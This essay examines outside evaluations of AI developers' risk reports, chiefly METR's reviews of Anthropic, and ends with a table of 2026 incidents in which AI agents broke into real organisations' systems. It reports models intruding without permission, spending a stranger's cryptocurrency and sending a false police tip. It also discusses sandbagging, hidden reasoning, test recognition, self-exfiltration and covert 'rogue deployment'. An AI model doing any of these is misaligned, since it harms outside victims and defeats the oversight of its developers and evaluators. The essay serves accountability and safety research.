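In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

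METR used figures from the confidential report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, Brinsa reports. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The speed-up is the current rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. At 1.97, Anthropic would make progress in 12 months that would have taken 23.6 months at the old pace. The threshold requires 24 months of progress, about 11 more days at the old pace, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR separately assessed Anthropic's research speed in October and put the speed-up at about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

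The missing sentence mattered because even a small error in the estimate could put the true speed-up above 2. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2 is then 46%. With a standard error of only 0.1, it is still 38%. Anthropic believed that its estimate was more likely to be too high, which would reduce these chances, but not enough for it to rule out a factor of 2. The public sentence conveyed only that the speed-up was below 2, when a fair summary would have said that it was probably below 2 but quite possibly above.

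The result also depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. Suppose scores on a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year on average, and by 18 points a year in the best sustained period. If they now rise by 32 points a year, that is 2.1 times the average rate but only 1.8 times the best rate. Anthropic's policy specifies the best period, which makes the threshold harder to cross. Someone still has to decide how long a good period must last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute much.

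METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers, but did not claim that it definitely had. This was close to what Anthropic had written in private. The two therefore largely agreed about the evidence, but the public statement differed from their shared view.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so calling it a lie would be unfair. It could also have been written innocently, since people who shorten a long argument tend to keep the central estimate and drop the doubts. But readers needed those doubts to know that the threshold might have been crossed. Commercial secrecy does not convincingly justify leaving them out. Anthropic had already revealed that its speed-up was significant and below 2, and a competitor would have learned little more from hearing that it might be slightly above 2.

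METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a company may have been able to cross this threshold without much immediate danger. thezvi expects developers who cross such a threshold to change it or find some other way to ignore it. He would rather they honoured it, because a commitment made in advance is of little use if a company can decide afterwards that a particular crossing does not count. A company can avoid this dispute by describing a borderline result as "not yet" over the threshold.

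METR's review came out on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published the report. That same week, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She bases this on METR's estimate for October, so her claim is about a later date than the August report covers. She did not take part in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed or see the unredacted version.

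Cotra's conclusion depends partly on the choice of baseline. According to Brinsa, METR compared progress in October 2026 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. AI may already have been helping Anthropic's researchers towards the end of that period. If so, the rate without AI was probably lower than METR's baseline, and Cotra's case is stronger than it looks. But METR's baseline is the rate over the whole period, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. A faster baseline would weaken her case.

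In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic again gives a figure close to 2, readers will need the margin of error and the baseline to interpret it.

### What METR saw in other reviews

The fullest comparison of a public report with its private version dates from October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would autonomously take harmful actions that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control.

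METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine possible sources of risk contributed little to the risk from Claude Opus 4. METR had seen much more than the public. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

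METR compared the two versions of the text and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. Only the passages on differences between models affected METR's conclusions. METR asked Anthropic to summarise them for the public, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers of that report could therefore be fairly confident that they knew where information was missing. Marking redactions works well for showing where a company has removed text, but it doesn't show whether the company has stated a conclusion more firmly in public than in private.

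METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the claim did not specify how complex the tasks had to be, and did not cover simple thoughts. A model might act on a harmful goal, or on recognising a test, without needing to write the thought down. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning without Anthropic's tests making it obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and so still agreed that the risk was low.

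METR also questioned whether some of Anthropic's evidence was relevant. Anthropic had cited how easily attackers could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model was too unreliable to carry out a complex plan. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model can be gullible and still capable. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a model might still pretend to be weak to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, while it waited for a better opportunity.

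METR's review improved Anthropic's report before the public saw it. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, although some of the 12 were new. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about the report Anthropic published after months of criticism, but weaker evidence about reports that no outsider has read in draft.

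Later reviews drew on different amounts of private material. METR (2026) read an unredacted 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a 3 March revision. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. In its full review of the February version, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model, including preliminary results from unreleased tests, which helped it judge Opus 4.6 on more than what Anthropic had chosen to provide.

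Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had access to much less evidence. They reviewed the August report using only its internal version, and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers with that access can check whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they have to take the evidence itself largely on trust. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

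METR had far better access when it reviewed the same August report's section on automated research. It had the private version and extensive other data from inside the company. Someone who hears only that METR reviewed the August report cannot tell that it examined one part of the argument much more thoroughly than another.

### Whether other developers' claims would hold up

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and 5 November 2026, all concerning Anthropic. The page covers only METR's own work, so other organisations may have done comparable reviews.

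METR has examined other companies in different ways. In October 2025 it published a summary of its advice to OpenAI on testing gpt-oss and of OpenAI's response. Such advice can improve an experiment, but giving it doesn't involve comparing OpenAI's published claims with its private evidence.

The widest exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful, but it concerns METR's assessment, not the accuracy of the companies' own documents.

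METR could find the August discrepancy only because Anthropic gave it both versions and let it publish its opinion. A company whose public claims differed badly from its private evidence would have more reason to refuse. The discrepancy therefore does not show that Anthropic is less honest than its competitors, and the reviews in which METR agreed with Anthropic are weak evidence of whether other developers' claims would match their private evidence.

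### An honest report of a weak test

METR found that one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could mislead readers in two ways. It misreported a good test, and it accurately reported another test that could not have settled the question.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought that the survey was weak evidence about the risk even with the answers counted correctly, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

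A hypothetical survey shows how a misreported count differs from a small sample. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job, and reports that all 20 said no. Even if the researchers are a random sample and judge the model correctly, up to 14% of all researchers could have jobs the model can do, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If one of the 20 never answered, the report was wrong, but correcting it raises the limit only to 15%. With 100 answers, all of them no, the limit would be about 3%. Although the miscount sounds more like misconduct, the sample size matters much more.

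A company could survey every employee about what a model can do, count every answer correctly and still get the wrong result if the employees misjudge the model. Someone who uses a model for an hour a day may not know what it could do with a week's work and better tools.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked part of the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it, and this speedup might also contribute to a catastrophe. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would therefore not show that it was having little effect on the pace of research.

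METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

METR then wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In this updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic could correct a miscount by editing the report, but fixing a weak survey would require more research.

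The two failures also call for different kinds of checking. Only someone with the original answers could have discovered that one was missing. An outsider who understands surveys could criticise a small sample if the company published the sample size and the questions. A developer that publishes its methods can therefore be criticised by many more people than it could give private access to.

### When a model recognises the test

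Behavioural tests can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason, then behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic listed this as a limitation in the August report but argued, according to thezvi, that it only partly undermined its behavioural assessments.

thezvi disagrees with Anthropic. Its argument may be reasonable for a typical model, but the tests are supposed to detect an untypical one. A model with dangerous aims would have more reason to look out for tests and to behave well when it found one, so he thinks the ability to recognise tests undermines them most when a model is dangerously misaligned.

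Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of dangerous models that do not recognise it. If none of the dangerous models recognise the test, it catches 45 of them, and the other 5 are among the 955 models that pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.5%.

If dangerous models recognise the test 20% of the time, and always behave well when they do, 14 of them pass, and a model that passes has about a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. If they recognise it 80% of the time, 41 pass and the chance is about 4%, hardly lower than before the test. In both cases, a developer who reports that its model passed is telling the truth.

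A developer can try to measure how often its models recognise tests, but most of the models it measures will not have dangerous aims. If those models recognise a test 20% of the time, a dangerous model might do so at a different rate. Even with private access to every test record, an outside evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had reported the results accurately and still not know how the model would have behaved if it had been sure it was not being observed.

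Much of Anthropic's argument in August depended on its claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to reason or act without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledged that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence came largely from tests in which models were bad at concealment. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might have been able to hide them from these tests.

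He also doubts Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The company overlooked several real intrusions by its models during a cybersecurity test until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Throughout that period, Anthropic could have reported its monitoring results accurately and still omitted the intrusions, because it didn't yet know about them.

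Results also depend on what a developer chooses to measure. In the August report, Anthropic published two very different results for Model 2, its most capable unreleased model. On an index of many standard tests, the model was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only the first result would probably conclude that little had changed. The second is more relevant to whether AI is speeding up research, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

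Outsiders can test a safeguard by attacking it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered novel vulnerabilities. Comparing the companies' public and private documents might not have revealed them, because a company cannot record a flaw it has not discovered.

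## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who want to see a developer's confidential material, as METR did for its reviews of Anthropic, have to accept conditions that largely determine what the public learns. In 2026 the leading companies promised evaluators more freedom than before, but in October the companies and evaluators were still arguing about what the promises meant.

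### What a contract can control

A developer's right to approve reports before publication matters most, because it lets the developer keep a critical report private without having to edit it. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, five reassuring and five alarming, and developers block three of the alarming ones. The public sees seven reports, five of them (71%) reassuring. Readers will be misled even if all seven are accurate and complete.

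A right to redact is weaker than a right to block publication, since the evaluator can still publish its conclusions. Redactions limited to customers' data will rarely hide anything important about risk, but a developer that may remove any non-public information can hide nearly all the evidence, because whatever an evaluator learns through special access is non-public by definition.

Evaluators also ask for the right to say that a developer removed something, and to say whether their conclusions depend on the removed material. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a conclusion had little evidence behind it or the developer removed the evidence.

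A developer can also keep evidence out of a document without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identified no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized their results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. It did publish its opinion that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so Anthropic's terms at the time allowed serious criticism.

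An evaluator's access limits what it can find. Someone who can only send questions to a model learns how it answers, while someone who can read internal records and interview staff may learn about an incident that no test would reveal. The developer can also limit what the evaluator is asked to examine. An evaluator hired to review tests of biological knowledge, for example, has little reason to mention a break-in.

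METR is funded by donations, so it avoids the most familiar conflict of interest, which is payment from the companies it evaluates. METR says donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors cannot supply Anthropic's internal records, so even a well-funded evaluator depends on the company for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. A company could choose only evaluators it expects to be lenient, let them publish whatever they want, and still get lenient reports.

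### Two reports from before the promises

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its early tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal trials, without formal arrangements or commitments on access. Under some later agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for approval.

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 improved on this. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models, and none had the right to approve the report. METR's unwelcome conclusion, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

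But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR drew attention to redactions only when it thought them highly relevant. Anonymity can leave readers knowing that something went wrong at one of four companies without knowing which. Any participant could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part. METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

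In August, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete records, and no redactions would have shown readers that anything was missing.

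OpenAI removed non-public information from the report and commented on the draft. In response to the comments, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

A developer's comments can make a report more accurate, because its staff may spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to assess. Many people read only the opening summary of a long report, so moving a criticism from the first page to the tenth can affect what they learn almost as much as deleting it. Readers cannot see such a change in the published version. In this case they know about the changes because the evaluators disclosed them, but they would need the earlier draft to judge how much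 the changes mattered. The evaluators also admitted that they had worried about deterring other developers, which is a reason for some caution, though a captured evaluator would be unlikely to admit this.

### What the companies promised and what they asked for

Dario Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence" over their findings, though companies could protect sensitive information. It wanted companies and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing began, and to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Later that month, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not say how to conduct it.

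On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked and the two sides established a relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

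The sources were anonymous, and people in a negotiation may have reasons to describe the other side unfavourably, but the companies' replies contradict less of the story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, but a company without that right could still have a great deal of control through redactions. Reuters also saw a contract with an evaluation firm and reported that some such contracts can bar firms from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

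The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable, and a careful evaluator can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

The negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. Staff are less likely to criticise their employer in front of a colleague, and METR asked on 14 October that its evaluators be allowed to interview people in private. If the ban on simultaneous work applied to whole organisations, METR could not embed one team at Anthropic while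 another worked inside OpenAI, which would make reports comparing several developers, such as the one in May, much harder to produce. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less damage.

Disputes about secrecy are hardest to resolve when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method that doubles the pace of improvement is valuable to competitors for the same reason it worries people who think AI is advancing too quickly.

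### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. The third adds access close to an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

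Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can require only limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

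Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Day-to-day access is similar, but METR has less authority because a bank cannot choose or refuse its inspectors.

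SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier. It had published a pilot review of the chemical and biological weapons section in Anthropic's previous risk report, and was now reviewing the same section of the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Starting cautiously is sensible because an inexperienced evaluator might misread a result or reveal something dangerous, but a company can correct a misreading by commenting on a draft, without any power to block it. An evaluator also has reason to avoid offending Anthropic if it needs the company's approval both to publish its report and to get better terms next time.

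Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, was to be another evaluator, and Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage.

The main arrangements of 2026 differed as follows:

| Arrangement | Could the company block the report? | What could it remove? | Could evaluators tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but it could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, and METR did so for redactions it thought highly relevant |
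| METR's assessment of research speed, August to October | No sign of a veto over METR's broadest conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's first tier | Yes | Anything, in effect, by refusing approval | Not announced |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Redactions, with no announced list | Yes, and they could dispute them |
| Anthropic's third tier | No | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and they could dispute them |
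| OpenAI's stated practice, October | Not seeking approval of the full text | Confidential information | Yes, if the redactions were major |

OpenAI had not announced a comparable set of tiers when it replied to Reuters. Mother Jones reported that the four evaluators OpenAI admitted in November worked under differing terms, so one evaluator's freedom to publish may not have applied to the others.

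### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In METR's assessment of research speed, the evaluators had wide access and Anthropic had an equally wide right to redact. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, along with test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones. Anthropic gave METR free access to models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

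The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a company makes in one year the progress that used to take about 23 months (18 to 34 months across the interval).

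That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to standard tests than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

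METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and said other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

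The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look fast. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated the models' growing real-world effect.

### What readers can check after the redactions

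Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it used this power to redact most of METR's most informative evidence. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and descriptions elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that METR considered important to its conclusions.

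The table shows readers roughly where the missing evidence mattered to the argument, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that its report did not make the evidence transparent, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

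METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop AI progress from continuing to speed up, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It reported that it had seen no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months, but it lacked confidence in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis itself, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so an outside expert who suspected that METR had overlooked a bottleneck would have had little information to check this with.

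Weaker evidence remained after the redactions. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* included this figure among its main points. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity is not the same as the speed of a whole company. Redactions can distort a report even when every remaining sentence is true, because readers learn the details of the weak evidence but only the outline of the strong evidence.

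Readers can still compare METR's estimate with Anthropic's published figures. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The figures are reasonably consistent, but METR also relied on Anthropic's index and test scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

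Outsiders can also test public models, but these show only part of the recent progress. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR identified the newest three only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the last of which finished training in September or October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can check the scores with their own tests. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration will remain much harder to check, because test scores show how fast models improved but not why.

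### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and many of those conclusions matched his own. Besides the commercial reason for the redactions, he gave a safety reason in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

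The safety argument is plausible, because someone who believes that AI is advancing too quickly should not want every developer to learn how to advance faster. The same argument would apply to reassuring evidence, so the redactions are not in themselves a bad sign. But outsiders need that same information about what caused the speed-up to predict whether it will continue. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by letting a second group of experts check the full assessment in confidence, much as Redwood Research proposes for risk reports, so that the public would not depend on one organisation's judgement.

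McCandlish also stressed that this project began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will treat METR's work in the third tier, where the announced terms are considerably stricter for the company. Customer data and legal advice could hardly account for most of what Anthropic removed in November. Details of model architecture might account for some of it, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets the term. If Anthropic removes as much from METR's first embedded report, either the categories are broader than they sounded or METR will have grounds to dispute the redactions publicly.

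## Who revealed the AI agent incidents of 2026, and how soon

Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for evidence, but a company may have its own records if an AI agent enters its systems. In 2026, agents from several developers reached real websites and computer systems without permission, mostly during training or tests. The public heard about these incidents from victims, journalists, researchers, a government tester and the developers themselves, which allows a rough comparison of how soon each source made incidents public.

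A developer has to notice what its agents did before it can decide whether to tell anyone. Only the time between noticing and publishing reflects a decision about disclosure, although a developer that rarely checks its records can go a long time without having to make that decision.

These are the main cases that had become public by mid-November:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first | Time from event to public | What later sources added |
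|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days | OpenAI's responsibility (21 July); missed warnings (August) |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | A METR review was planned |
| Claude and GPT models targeted real people in UK government tests | 25–28 July | Not stated | UK AI Security Institute, by 5 August | About 8 days | How hard Claude was to divert (October) |
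| An OpenAI model attacked a real website in an outside test | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, by 5 August | Unknown | Nothing found |
| A Meta model broke into another company | Not stated | Not stated | The Information, about 5 August | Unknown | Meta's brief confirmation |
| Gemini broke into three companies | May | July | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September | About 4 months | Google's reason for its silence |
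| OpenAI agents used public wikis and attacked RubyGems | May | Not stated | Outside researchers, September | About 4 months | Similar activity on Wikimedia sites (October) |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Public in late September; government told on 10 September | About 3 months | A forensic investigation |
| Agents tried to break into a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | Link to OpenAI unconfirmed | Transluce, 28 September | Up to 4 months | Canada saw no sign of a breach |
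| Claude sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Not stated | Anthropic, 9 October | 12 weeks | Nothing found |
| Four further OpenAI cases, including use of someone's cryptocurrency | June | August or September for three | OpenAI, mid-October | About 4 months | Nothing found |
| Agents said to be Gemini probed Epoch AI's site | 20 October | Not stated | The experimenters and Epoch AI, by 16 November | Up to 4 weeks | Epoch AI could not confirm the model |

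Developers were the first to disclose in four of the twelve rows. All four disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, although some of the incidents date from April and June. OpenAI's four June cases share one row, and if each had its own, developers would have been first in seven of fifteen. With so few cases, one or two more could change which route looks best.

### How long developers took to notice

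Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after it ended, but did not know whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anyone could download. OpenAI's staff discovered that the model was theirs while investigating a separate alert. They contacted Hugging Face about some stolen access keys and learned that it had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

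OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, the day after it found the connection. It deserves some credit for its speed, especially as it may have had no legal duty to report the break-in, but it probably could not have kept the secret for long. Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert did go off on 19 July, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the company later said that nothing at the time suggested a link with Hugging Face. The July statement also did not mention the warnings from the preceding weeks.

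Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's admission. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting, notified the victims three days later, and published the report three days after that. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April.

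The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic called its review "proactive" and wrote in the same post that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it. Both descriptions are fair. Nobody had accused Anthropic of anything, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure showed it what to look for.

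OpenAI was slower to notice several other cases. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing Fortune, reports that in mid-October OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one of the four, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it without the owner's permission. OpenAI's incident page then listed 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest was from 6 October, so OpenAI had published it within weeks. This may mean its monitoring has improved, but any October cases that OpenAI was slow to discover would not yet have appeared on the page.

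Telling the victim and telling the public are separate decisions. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. A company may need some of that time to confirm what its agent did, but a victim that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot check for damage. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes an intrusion that needed such a check, in which an agent read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal Australian government server.

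In the cases with known dates, much of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. A promise to publish every known incident within a week would not have helped the victims of Anthropic's models between April and July, but it would have made a large difference in the Medicare and Google cases.

### One testing company and four developers

Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The four companies faced similar events within a few months, so the differences in what they disclosed are probably due more to the companies than to the events.

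Anthropic published the most detail, including four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. OpenAI disclosed its case in a post on outside testing. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these incidents, recorded the post on 5 August.

Meta disclosed its incident on the same day, but a leak seems to have forced it to. The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a Meta model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. The changes were an important detail about the damage, but outsiders could not verify them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carries Meta's confirmation. Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described the statement as very brief and vague.

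Google learned of its three incidents in July but did not disclose them until September, when the Wall Street Journal approached it. Willison presumes the newspaper had received a tip. Google said it had not considered the incidents worth disclosing because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined it was inside a real company's systems.

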